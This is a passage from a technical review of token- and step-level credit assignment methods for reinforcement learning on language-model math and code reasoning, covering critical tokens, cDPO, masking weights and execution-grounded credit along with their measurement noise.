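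A hint in the prompt can have a similar effect. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model 100 stories in which the author had probably behaved badly and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt said that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained a consequential step. The hint largely determined the answer before the model began reasoning, so the starting value already included its effect and little credit was left for the reasoning.

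Estimating advantages takes many continuations, and having a language model read a solution and judge which steps mattered would take much less compute. Du and colleagues tried this and found that the best unmodified judge did better than chance but fell far short of what the data allowed. They then trained models for the task. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers. One reason may be that a model often commits to a wrong answer in the last step, which is easy to spot. Methods that rely on a judge to assign credit may therefore work worse on the correct solutions they are meant to reinforce.

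### Whether zero is the right credit

Suppose a model must evaluate "(true or false) and true". It first writes that "true or false" is true, then gets the right answer. If it had written that this part is false, it would have got the answer wrong. But if the model never makes this mistake, its chance of success is 100% both before and after the first step, so the step has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues discuss a case like this, in which a logically necessary step earns no credit. They write, "This is not a flaw", because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict about the model's success.

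This is a strong argument when the credit is used for training. Suppose the model gets the first step right 98% of the time, and that it always succeeds when the step is right and always fails when it is wrong. The right step then earns a credit of 0.02, and the wrong one earns −0.98. The model learns about the step mostly from its rare mistakes, and once it stops making them, it has nothing left to learn about that step.

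As an explanation of a particular solution, 0.02 is misleading, because the answer depended entirely on that step. Du and colleagues derive a version of the advantage that compares a step only with its alternatives and leaves out the chance that the model would have written the same step again:

$$A_{\text{alt}}(s, a) = \frac{A(s, a)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes step $a$ after the text $s$. The right step now gets $0.02 / 0.02 = 1$, which matches how much depended on it. But the formula doesn't help with overdetermination, because "are thieves" has an advantage of zero after "You idiot", and zero divided by any positive number is still zero. The formula is also undefined when the model is certain to write the step, because the denominator is then zero.

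Both sides can be right because they measure different things. The advantage measures how much a choice adds to expected reward, given how the model currently writes, while a judgment of singular causation concerns what produced this particular text. Pan and Schölkopf describe the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the reward, but it is an average over everything that might follow the action, not a finding about what did follow. Zhang also warns against treating predictive value and causal contribution as a single quantity called credit.

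The distinction matters when researchers interpret zero credit. Du and colleagues found that fewer solutions to easier problems had consequential steps, and suggest that the reasoning there is largely superfluous. It may be, but the result would be the same if the model needed every step and wrote each one reliably. Making the model answer without any reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

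### Changing the writer or the starting point

Having a different model finish the text can give more informative credit. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that rewarding a model for its own advantages, on top of the outcome reward, produces the same update as the outcome reward alone. They instead measure each step's advantage under a second model, called a prover. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from any step and a very weak one fails from any step, so in both cases the advantages don't distinguish good steps from bad.

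In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, this extra reward raised accuracy by more than 6%, and training needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with outcome rewards alone. They also found that a prover could help train a model stronger than itself.

A prover can reveal some concealed causes but not others. If a more forgetful writer finished the woman's letter to the plumber, they might not add a postscript to supply a missing phone number, so the first line would get credit for including the number. But nobody can finish a reply that begins "You idiot" in a way that makes it harmless, so the accusation that follows has an advantage of zero no matter who finishes the reply.

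Another approach starts measuring from a different point. In the method described in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, the model identifies its own first mistake in a failed solution, returns to the point just before it, and writes four new endings. Each ending's credit depends on how its reward compares with the average of the four, which is a rough estimate of the value at the reset point. Training adjusts only the newly written tokens.

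This avoids the problem that correcting only one of two mistakes doesn't rescue a solution. Going back to before the first mistake removes both, while going back only as far as the second leaves the first in place.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to choose the reset point carefully. If only one position in ten offers much room for improvement, picking positions at random requires 100 times as many samples to guarantee improvement as using a method that can recognize those positions. In practice, random resets did about as well as GRPO. Resetting to the place where the model identified a likely mistake gave the best results on seven of ten tests for one model and six of ten for another.

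There is reason for some caution about these gains. On Olympiad problems, the type used in training, the first model scored 25.5% afterwards, compared with 26.0% before any training. Its improvement came in other subjects, and some of those results varied widely between runs.

The method needs far less computation than estimating a value after every step, because it uses only about eight solutions or endings per problem, plus the search for the mistake. The search is its weak point. On programming problems, about half of the resets came after the first mistake, according to a stronger model's check. At least one of the four new endings was correct in 16.3% of those cases, compared with 28.7% when the reset came early enough.

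## Training on tokens that have no working substitute

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) look for the token after which a solution almost never reaches the right answer, and train the model to avoid such tokens. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) look for tokens in correct solutions that the model can't replace without getting the answer wrong, and train on those alone. Both groups call these "critical tokens" and define them by what happens when the model regenerates the rest of the solution. This test can miss a token that helped cause the outcome if the model compensates for its absence.

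### The point of no return

Lin and colleagues' definition works as follows:

1. Take a wrong solution and have the model finish it 64 times from each token.
2. Score each token by the share of continuations that reach the right answer.
3. Choose the first token that scores zero and has only scores below 5% after it.

In one solution the critical token was "owed". No continuation from it succeeded, while putting "paid" in its place made success much more likely.

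A critical token was found in 199 of 200 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B. Some token will nearly always qualify, because hardly any continuation can succeed once a solution has stated a wrong answer. A better test was to ban the critical token and let the model choose another. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, and more than 90% of the solutions could be corrected within 64 attempts.

In 65% of school problems and 87% of competition problems, the critical token was not the one that human annotators marked as the error. In the competition problems, the critical token usually came before the marked token.

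The rule can also pick the wrong one of two mistakes. Suppose a solution has an 80% chance of success. A slip cuts this to 20%, because the model sometimes catches it, and a second slip cuts it to zero. The rule picks the second slip, although the first did three times as much damage. The other arrangements of causes give these results:

- **Overdetermination.** If the first slip was fatal by itself, the rule picks it and ignores the second, even if the second would also have been fatal.
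- **Preemption.** If the model would have made another fatal mistake anyway, its chance was already near zero before the slip. The rule then picks an earlier token, perhaps the first word of the solution, which did no harm.
- **Joint causation.** If the solution contains two independent routes to the answer, it fails only when both go wrong. The first fault leaves the chance of success high, so the second gets all the blame.

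In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead look for sharp drops in the chance of success, including drops that leave it above zero. They restarted wrong solutions from just before the first such drop and, in separate runs, from just before Lin and colleagues' critical token. Restarting before the drop corrected more solutions in 18 of 19 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B on one set of school problems, its average success rate was 43%, compared with 12% for restarting before the critical token.

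### Penalizing tokens typical of wrong solutions

Finding one critical token by this search took an average of 581,425 extra tokens for a school problem and 7.6 million for a competition problem. For training, Lin and colleagues therefore use a cheaper estimate, in a method called cDPO:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each training problem and sort them into right and wrong.
2. Train one copy of the model on right solutions and another on the most common kinds of wrong ones.
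3. Score every token of a wrong solution by how probable each copy finds it.
4. Train the original model on pairs of right and wrong solutions, penalizing the low-scoring tokens in the wrong ones most.

With the setting they used, the score of token $y_t$ is

$$s_t = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{P^{+}(y_t)^2}{P^{-}(y_t)},$$

where $P^{+}$ is the probability according to the copy trained on right solutions, $P^{-}$ is the probability according to the other copy, and $Z$ makes the scores of all possible tokens at that position add up to 1.

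The last step adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. For a right solution $y^{+}$ and a wrong one $y^{-}$, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}_t)} \;-\; \sum_t (1-s_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}_t)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary DPO is the same formula without the factor $(1-s_t)$.

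cDPO doesn't select a fixed share of tokens, since every token of the wrong solution gets a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some point. The first copy gives the right one 90% and the wrong one 10%, and the second copy gives them 40% and 60%. The wrong token then scores 0.008 and gets a weight of 0.99. But if the choice is between two equally good words, and both copies give each word 50%, the chosen word scores 0.5. It gets half the full penalty although it did nothing wrong.

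cDPO's score doesn't measure whether a token changed the outcome. This makes it a weak causal test, but it helps when a failure is overdetermined. If a solution contains two errors, either of which alone would make the answer wrong, the model copy trained on correct solutions may assign both a low probability, and cDPO can then penalize both.

Three models trained with cDPO averaged 77.2% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 67.0% before training and about 71% with ordinary DPO. The strongest alternative, which combines DPO with imitation of correct solutions, reached 75.4%. On MATH-500, cDPO scored 33.4% and that alternative 32.3%.

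Most of the tokens that cDPO adjusts may contribute little. In a later comparison by Ko and colleagues using Llama-3.1-8B, cDPO updated 3.2 million token positions and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.2% to 84.7%. A version of DPO that updated only 20,848 positions, all where the chance of success dropped, reached 84.6%. This version did better than cDPO on MATH-500 and worse on another set of school problems.

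### Keeping only the irreplaceable tokens

Ruan and colleagues start from correct solutions:

1. Have the model solve each training problem, always writing the token it considers most likely, and keep the solutions that are right.
2. At each token, substitute the model's second choice and let it finish the solution, again always writing its most likely token. Do the same with its third choice.
3. Mark the original token as critical if both new solutions are wrong.
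4. Train the model to reproduce the critical tokens, and leave the others out of the calculation.

With $c_t = 1$ for a critical token and 0 for any other, the quantity to minimize is

$$-\frac{\sum_t c_t \log P(y_t \mid Q, y_{<t})}{\sum_t c_t},$$

where $Q$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the solution before token $y_t$, and the sums run over all the solutions.

They trained five models on GSM8K problems and tested them on eleven sets of mathematical problems. For comparison, they trained on all tokens, on the tokens where the model was least certain (those with the highest entropy), and on the tokens with the highest attention scores, which measure how strongly the model draws on a token when processing others. These last two sets were the same size as the critical set. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

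| Model | Share of tokens critical | Before training | All tokens | Highest entropy | Highest attention | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6 | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

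Training on critical tokens gave the best average for every model. Its lead over training on all tokens ranged from 0.5 points for Llama to 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

Numbers made up more than 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama. This makes sense because few other numbers can replace 84, whereas "determine" can replace "calculate".

In the egg problem from an earlier section, the rule drops both calculations of the answer along with the filler. The solution calculates the number of eggs in 17 boxes as 120 + 84 and again as twice 102. If we change 120 to 130 and the model still writes the second calculation and relies on it, the answer is right, so 120 is not critical. By the time the model writes 102, the first calculation already gives the answer, so 102 isn't critical either.

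Preemption has the same result. If the model recalculates and corrects 130, 120 isn't critical. In a solution with only the first route, 120 and 84 are joint causes, and the rule keeps both as long as the model doesn't correct the change.

### Whether the discarded causes matter

Models improved under this rule even though it discards tokens that contributed to the right answer. One explanation is that training on concealed causes is unnecessary, because the model can reach the right answer without any one of them. Another is that training on them would help, but the rule also drops many idle tokens, and dropping those helps more than dropping the concealed causes hurts.

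Ruan and colleagues tried looser versions of the rule on Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 57.2% when they kept a token if either substitute failed, 58.7% when they kept it if the second choice failed, and 59.2% when they required both to fail. Each set of kept tokens contains the next, so accuracy rose as they excluded more tokens that had a working substitute. But each exclusion could have removed both idle tokens and concealed causes, so the results don't show which removal raised accuracy.

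Part of the gain may come from training on fewer tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the sets chosen by entropy and by attention each gave 2.6 of the 6.4 points, although neither method checks the outcome. The paper doesn't include a set of randomly chosen tokens, which would have been a useful comparison, but *Entropy Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, includes one.

In *Entropy Is Not Enough*, choosing tokens by entropy consistently beat random choice on text-only problems, but did little better on problems with images. Results can therefore depend on which tokens a method keeps as well as how many.

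Dropping too many tokens can also do harm. In *TIP* (2026), a small model learned from a larger model's judgement of the small model's text. Training on the half of the tokens with the highest entropy matched or beat training on all of them in most tests, but training on fewer than half often gave worse results than training on all.

Ruan and colleagues' set-up also limits the harm from giving concealed causes no credit. The solutions consist of the model's own first choices, and leaving a token out of training puts no direct pressure on the model to stop writing it. The second route in the egg solution gets no credit, but the model will probably still use it next time. The harm could be greater if training also rewarded short answers, or if the solutions came from a stronger model and contained methods the learner didn't know.

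They partly tested the last case by training Qwen2.5-3B on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. Training on only the larger model's critical tokens worked better than training on all tokens. However, the smaller model could already solve 71.1% of the training problems.

The results therefore support only the claim that dropping idle tokens helps the model more than dropping concealed causes may hurt it. A direct test would change two places at once to find concealed causes, then compare training on the critical set plus those causes with training on the critical set plus the same number of idle tokens.

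### Running the same test three times

Both definitions depend on what happens when the model continues from a single token. Matteson examined how far such results can be trusted, using school problems and tokens where the model's first choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as its second. Matteson measured each token's credit, using $K$ continuations from the token and $K$ from the best alternative, in three passes:

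1. Continue from the stored internal state that the model was in when it wrote the token.
2. Repeat the first pass with the same requests and random seeds.
3. Clear the stored state, feed the text back in, and continue with the same seeds.

The second pass shows how much the measurement varies when nothing has changed, and the third shows how much more it varies when researchers feed the text back in, as they usually do in published methods.

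The passes can differ because the rounding errors mentioned earlier depend on how the computer groups its additions. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads 100 tokens and then writes 50, which groups its additions differently from a model that reads all 150 at once. Other requests the system is handling at the same time can also change the grouping. A tiny difference can tip a close choice between two tokens, and the rest of the text then diverges.

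The table shows how often the credit changed between positive, negative and zero compared with the first pass, counting only positions with nonzero credit in at least one pass. The overlap columns compare the tokens that each pass would select as critical, those with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. Overlap is the number of tokens selected in both passes divided by the number selected in either.

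| Model and setting | Changed: text fed back in | Changed: exact repeat | Overlap: text fed back in | Overlap: exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, $K=4$ | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, $K=8$ | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, $K=16$ | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, most likely tokens only, $K=1$ | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO, $K=4$ | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
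| Phi-4-mini, $K=4$ | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant, $K=4$ | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Matteson counted only positions where the first pass gave a nonzero credit, the increase from feeding the text back in was smaller, at 7 to 21 percentage points instead of 14 to 28. At most 6.2% of credits in any setting switched between positive and negative, and most changes were to or from zero. With four continuations, the credit can change only in steps of 1/4, so one different outcome is enough to move it off zero or across the selection cutoff.

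The $K=1$ setting most resembles Ruan and colleagues' rule, which uses one continuation per substitute. Their rule covers all tokens, including many that are not close choices, so its error rate may be lower.

The last row used batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever else the system is processing. With it, all three passes agreed at all 395 positions tested. Such software used to be slow. According to Xin and colleagues, the versions built into two widely used systems take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own version takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

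### What a credit of zero can mean

A measurement from a small sample can be inaccurate even when batch-invariant software makes it repeatable. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time with the original token and 40% with the substitute. With four continuations of each, the measured credit is zero 23% of the time and has the wrong sign 17% of the time. If the token makes no difference and the model succeeds half the time either way, the measured credit is zero 27% of the time. A zero is therefore almost as likely for a token that matters as for one that doesn't. About 29% of tokens with no effect would reach the cutoff of 0.5 and count as critical.

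Even 64 continuations can be too few when researchers test every token. Ko and colleagues counted a drop in the chance of success only if it passed a statistical test, which required a measured fall of at least 18 percentage points. They found 709 drops in 1,610 solutions. About 29% were at tokens that the model gave a probability above 99%. Writing such a token can lower the chance of success by less than 1 point, so these measured drops must be almost entirely noise. This would explain why training on them helped less than training on the other drops, and barely changed the accuracy of the largest model.

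The cause is probably the number of tests. If the chance of success stays at 50%, about 3 tokens in 1,000 will pass this test by luck, or roughly one in a solution of 300 tokens.

Smaller effects take more continuations to detect. With success rates near 50%, detecting a 20-point difference four times out of five takes about 98 continuations from each of the two tokens. A 10-point difference takes 392, as Du and colleagues calculated, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,570. These figures allow a 5% risk of a false alarm for a single token. Keeping the risk of any false alarm at 5% across a 300-token solution raises the number for a 10-point difference from 392 to about 1,060.

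Pooling results from neighboring tokens can reduce the number of continuations needed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 continuations per token and found that, in small samples, most of the variation from one token to the next was noise. Averaging within stretches where the chance of success was steady made 5 continuations per token as informative as 25, and 30 as informative as about 100. Averaging did not help around the largest jumps in the chance of success.

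Three controls would help to identify noise:

- **Compare the original token with itself.** Two sets of continuations from the same token, with different random seeds, show how large a difference chance alone produces. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a similar control for changes to a prompt.
- **Repeat the run with the same seeds,** or use batch-invariant software. This measures or removes the effect of rounding.
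- **Test the selected tokens again with new continuations.** Ko and colleagues did this, and for Qwen3-4B's correct solutions to MATH-500 problems, the average chance of success was 62% before the first drop and 61% after it. Most of those drops had disappeared.

With enough continuations, these controls can show that a token's credit really is close to zero, but not whether the token is idle or a concealed cause, because regeneration gives both a credit of zero however large the sample. Distinguishing them requires a second change, such as preventing the model from writing a deleted idea again or introducing an error into the other route to the answer. In the egg solution, changing 102 makes the answer wrong once the first calculation is also wrong, while removing "Let me be careful here" still has no effect.

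## Weighting text by what breaks when it is masked: gains in arithmetic, none in code

Ruan and colleagues either train on a token or ignore it, and they need the model to generate new endings to decide which. Khandoga and colleagues instead use their fixed-text edit to give each passage a graded weight, which should be low if another part of the text can do the same job. This weighting raised the accuracy of three small models on school arithmetic by about one percentage point but did not improve results on programming.

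### From a masked passage to a weight

The starting point is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives every token of a solution the same credit. A program picks out up to ten passages per solution by looking for arithmetic expressions, intermediate calculations and sentence boundaries. A passage's importance, $I$, is the fall in the log-probability of the solution's own final answer when padding replaces the passage. Every token in the passage then gets the weight

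$$w = 0.5 + 3.5\cdot\frac{I - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} - I_{\min}},$$

where $I_{\min}$ and $I_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest importance in the same solution. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Tokens outside these passages keep a weight of 1, and the final answer gets 1.5. Training multiplies each token's credit by its weight.

These weights are relative, so the least important passage always gets 0.5 and the most important always gets 4, even if masking any of them would hardly change the answer. In a very redundant solution, the formula stretches small and perhaps accidental differences over the whole range. A cause concealed by redundancy stays in training, but its credit may be halved.

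One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. A buffet has 36 dishes, and Oliver avoids mango but can pick it out of two of them. The solution finds that 10 dishes contain mango, calculates 36 − 10 + 2 = 28, and concludes that Oliver can eat 28 dishes. The calculation of how many dishes contain fresh mango scored 806, the opening line "Break down the problem step by step" 387, the closing statement 190, and the final calculation 102, the lowest of the nine passages. The formula gives them weights of 4, 1.9, 0.9 and 0.5.

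Khandoga and colleagues explain the last score by saying that the subtraction is mechanical once the mango dishes have been counted. Overdetermination would explain it too, because 28 appears in both the calculation and the closing statement, and masking either one leaves the other to copy from. Whatever the reason, a line of filler got almost four times the weight of the calculation that produced the answer.

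The size of the scores is also puzzling. Masking one heading raised an answer's log-probability by 633, so the log-probability must have been −633 or lower before. That is far too low for a single number that the model had just written. Either the scores are on a different scale, or the text that counts as the answer is much longer than a number. A change of scale would not affect training, because the weights depend only on the scores' relative sizes.

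The scores look more sensible across many solutions. Among 13,737 passages, chains of calculations made up 28.3% of those with the highest importance and 2.5% of those with low importance. Masking made the answer more probable in 3.5% of cases, mostly in wrong solutions.

### Three models and three seeds

Khandoga and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps on problems from GSM8K, with three random seeds, and tested it on 1,319 others. They included two controls. One gave every token a random weight between 0.5 and 4, and the other inverted the scores, so that the most important passages got the lowest weights. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

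| Model | Masking weights | DAPO | Random | Inverted | Gain over DAPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.3 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 0.90 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 1.09 | 0.002 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 0.76 | 0.125 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the weights had no real effect. Only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B has a p-value below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Each model had only three runs, and one percentage point is about 13 test problems. For accuracy averaged over all of training, the p-values were 0.035 and 0.049 for the two Qwen models and 0.61 for Llama. Masking also made training take 32% to 74% longer.

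The controls are more convincing than the gains, and they suggest that the scores carry information about which text to train on. Random weights average 2.25, so they should reproduce any benefit from making larger updates, but they did no better than DAPO overall. Inverted weights did worst with every model, trailing the masking weights by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

That information need not be causal. Longer passages tended to score higher (correlation 0.56), as did passages with calculations. A rule that favored long passages full of numbers might have worked just as well, and neither control excludes this.

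More than four-fifths of the passages that Khandoga and colleagues analyzed came from wrong solutions. In these, the score measures how much a passage supports the wrong answer the model gave, which can be an advantage. Suppose a solution reads "Apples: 3 × 4 = 13. Pears: 2 × 5 = 11. Total: 24." The right total is 22. Correcting either slip alone gives 23, which is still wrong, so the slips overdetermine the error and a test based on correctness detects neither. But the slips are joint causes of the answer 24, so masking either one should make 24 less probable, and the masking score can detect both.

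### Raising or lowering the credit of sensitive tokens

A related method masks single tokens. In outcome-grounded advantage reshaping (OAR), which Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, introduced, the importance of token $t$ is

$$I_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P\,\|\,P^{(t)}\big].$$

Here $P$ is the model's distribution over answers given the solution as written, and $P^{(t)}$ is its distribution when padding replaces token $t$. Tokens that score below a threshold lose credit and those that score above it gain credit, by up to a factor of three. A final rescaling keeps the solution's total credit the same. A version that uses less compute estimates all the scores at once from the model's response to small random changes in its input.

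With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on five sets of math problems rose from 51.3 under GRPO to 53.7 with masking and 53.2 with the cheaper version. Random weights gave 51.1. Training took 4.2 times as long per token with masking and 1.4 times as long with the cheaper version. On MATH-500, the cheaper version scored 78.1% with one threshold and 74.2% with another, below GRPO's 75.8%.

The researchers checked the scores against a substitution test like the one Ruan and colleagues used. The masking scores identified more of the tokens whose replacement changed the outcome than entropy did. However, masking and substitution both change one token at a time, so their agreement is no evidence about tokens whose role another token could fill.

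He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, did the apparent opposite, lowering the credit of sensitive tokens, and they report gains too. Their method, counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR), leaves the solution unchanged and alters the prompt. One version of the prompt declares the solution correct and praises it lavishly, and another declares it wrong and condemns it. For each added statement $c$, the shift at token $y_t$ is

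$$z_t^{c} = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_{<t}$ is the solution so far. A token's sensitivity is the larger of its two shifts, ignoring the sign. Tokens with a sensitivity above 0.05 lose up to 20% of their credit, and a rescaling again preserves the total. Averaged over five sets of competition problems, accuracy was 53.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 49.0% under GRPO, and 73.3% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.2%.

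"Sensitive" means different things in the two methods. OAR measures how much the answer depends on a token. CSCR measures how much a token depends on the model being told the outcome, which reveals little about whether the token helped. Of the tokens affected by both praise and condemnation, 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction under both. The most sensitive tokens by CSCR's measure were words such as "So", "But" and "Wait", while digits and mathematical operators hardly shifted.

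Masking a digit is more likely to change an answer than masking "So". OAR should therefore treat digits as sensitive and give them more credit for that reason. CSCR defines sensitivity differently and gives digits more credit because they are not sensitive by its definition. Both methods probably move credit from connecting words to calculations, so both can report gains without contradiction.

It is less clear that this shift explains the gains from CSCR. He et al. also tried raising the credit of sensitive tokens by up to 20%, which beat GRPO too, but by less. The change in credit is also small. Only about 15% to 18% of tokens reacted to either prompt, so by these figures the others gain less than 4% each. Larger reductions in credit made training collapse. Each accuracy figure averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces random variation from testing but not from training.

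Neither score reliably measures the value of a "Wait" that leads the model to find a mistake. If OAR masks the word, the model can still read the correction that follows, and CSCR doesn't measure the word's effect on the answer.

### A program with two faults

Khandoga and colleagues also tested their weights on MBPP+, a collection of short Python programming problems. At its best checkpoint, the model trained with masking weights solved 53.7% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for DAPO at its best. It was 1.1 points ahead of DAPO after 25 steps and 2.9 behind after 250, and the researchers regard the results as largely noise.

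They suggest that correctness in code is spread over many parts. A mathematical solution leads to one number, whereas a program needs correct conditions, variables and return statements, so masking one of them does less damage. They add that their search for passages, which was designed for arithmetic, misses conditions, loops and function calls.

A small program helps to test the first explanation. It should add up the prices in an order, take 10% off if they come to more than 100, and add 5 for delivery:

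```python
def cost(prices):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.1    # should be 0.9
    return total - 5           # should be + 5
```

Suppose there are two tests, one for an order of two items at 60 each and one for a single item at 20.

| Version | Two items at 60 (should cost 113) | One item at 20 (should cost 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 7 | 15 |
| Only the discount corrected | 103 | 15 |
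| Only the delivery charge corrected | 17 | 25 |
| Both corrected | 113 | 25 |

If the reward is 1 for passing both tests and 0 otherwise, correcting either fault alone changes nothing, so a single-change test blames neither.

The correct program gives the opposite result because it needs all four of its parts to pass the tests: the sum, the condition, the discount and the delivery charge. A serious error in any one of them makes at least one test fail, so each part gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 4, although the reward is only 1.

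This only partly supports Khandoga and colleagues' explanation. If correctness depends on many parts together, a score based on test results should be high for all of them, not low. Such scores would still be useless as weights, because they don't distinguish one part from another. If all four scores were equal, the formula would give each part the minimum weight of 0.5, less than the text around them. Slight differences between the scores would spread the weights from 0.5 to 4 for no good reason.

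But a school arithmetic problem that takes four calculations also needs all four to be right, so the number of necessary parts can't be the only difference between arithmetic and code.

A more important difference may be that their measure uses probabilities and never runs the program. In a mathematical solution, the text includes the result of each step, and the model uses it to predict the answer. The output of a program appears nowhere in its text. If padding replaces the discount line in the correct version, `return total + 5` is still an obvious way to finish, because the problem statement mentions the delivery charge. The discount line would therefore score low, although the program no longer works without it. The measure could thus miss the high scores that a correct program should produce. It also cannot be relied on to find the two faults, because it measures how well they fit the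 surrounding text and not what they do to the output.

The search for passages might alone explain the null result on code. Tokens outside the chosen passages keep a weight of 1, so if the search misses most of the code that matters, the method differs little from DAPO on code. A better experiment would split each program into statements, damage them one at a time and run the tests.

### Finding where a program goes wrong

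Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, do run the code. They run a faulty program and a correct reference solution on the first test that the faulty program fails, and record the variables in both. A second language model then finds the earliest point where the two differ in a way that matters. They assign all the blame to the code at that point and none to anything after it. In one example, a program that should find the longest strictly increasing sequence used ≥ instead of >. Given the numbers 1, 3, 3 and 5, it first went wrong when it compared the two 3s, so the whole penalty went to that comparison.

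In the order program, which fault gets blamed depends on which test comes first. With two items at 60, the runs first differ at the discount, where the total is 12 instead of 108. With one item at 20, the discount line never runs, so they first differ at the delivery charge. In either case one fault gets all the blame, which is better than neither getting any. The other fault gets none until the model stops making the first mistake, and then it becomes the earliest difference.

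This method solved 82.1% of HumanEval problems, compared with 79.0% for GRPO, and 68.9% of MBPP problems, compared with 67.4%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gain there is about five problems. Training took 18% longer. On HumanEval, crediting the last difference gave 80.2% and crediting a random point in the run gave 79.6%, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the right place to credit.

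The second model also has to be good enough at finding faults. Kumar and colleagues argue that even a 1.5-billion-parameter model was useful for this, because the model trained with it became better at programming than the 1.5-billion-parameter model itself. But that trained model scored 78.9% and 66.1%, slightly below GRPO on both sets. The method also needs a correct solution to compare with, and it treats programs with a very different structure as violations even if they would work.

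Some failures occur because necessary code is missing, so no existing line is at fault. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to trace successes instead. When an action on a generated web page works, the method records which functions ran and raises their share of the credit, with less for functions deeper in the call chain. This avoids blaming the wrong code for a failure, but it can credit functions that ran without contributing to the result.

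Research on locating and repairing faults in existing programs has had similar problems. *SemLoc* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite one suspect statement at a time, then reruns the tests. No single rewrite would make the order program pass them all. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on a technique that makes small deliberate changes to a program, notes that traditional methods often struggle when several faults are present. According to *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (2026), language models repair the simplest bugs much more often than bugs that involve several lines. A repair that requires changing two lines is hard to find by changing one line at a time, whether the lines contain two faults or one.

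### Credit from separate tests

Scoring each test separately reveals one of the two faults in the order program. Correcting the delivery charge makes the second test pass and raises the reward from 0 to 1/2. Correcting the discount still does not change the reward until the delivery charge is right, and adding tests would not help, because every order includes delivery.

Most methods that use separate tests apply them to whole programs, not to tokens. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) describes a method that traces the problems a style checker finds to the responsible tokens, but spreads test results evenly over all the code because it can't trace them precisely.

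Even for whole programs, partial credit gave no reliable improvement by the end of training in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only complete success. Partial credit did speed up early learning in one set-up. Qwen3-4B solved 44.2% of problems at the first attempt after training with partial credit and 46.4% after training without it.

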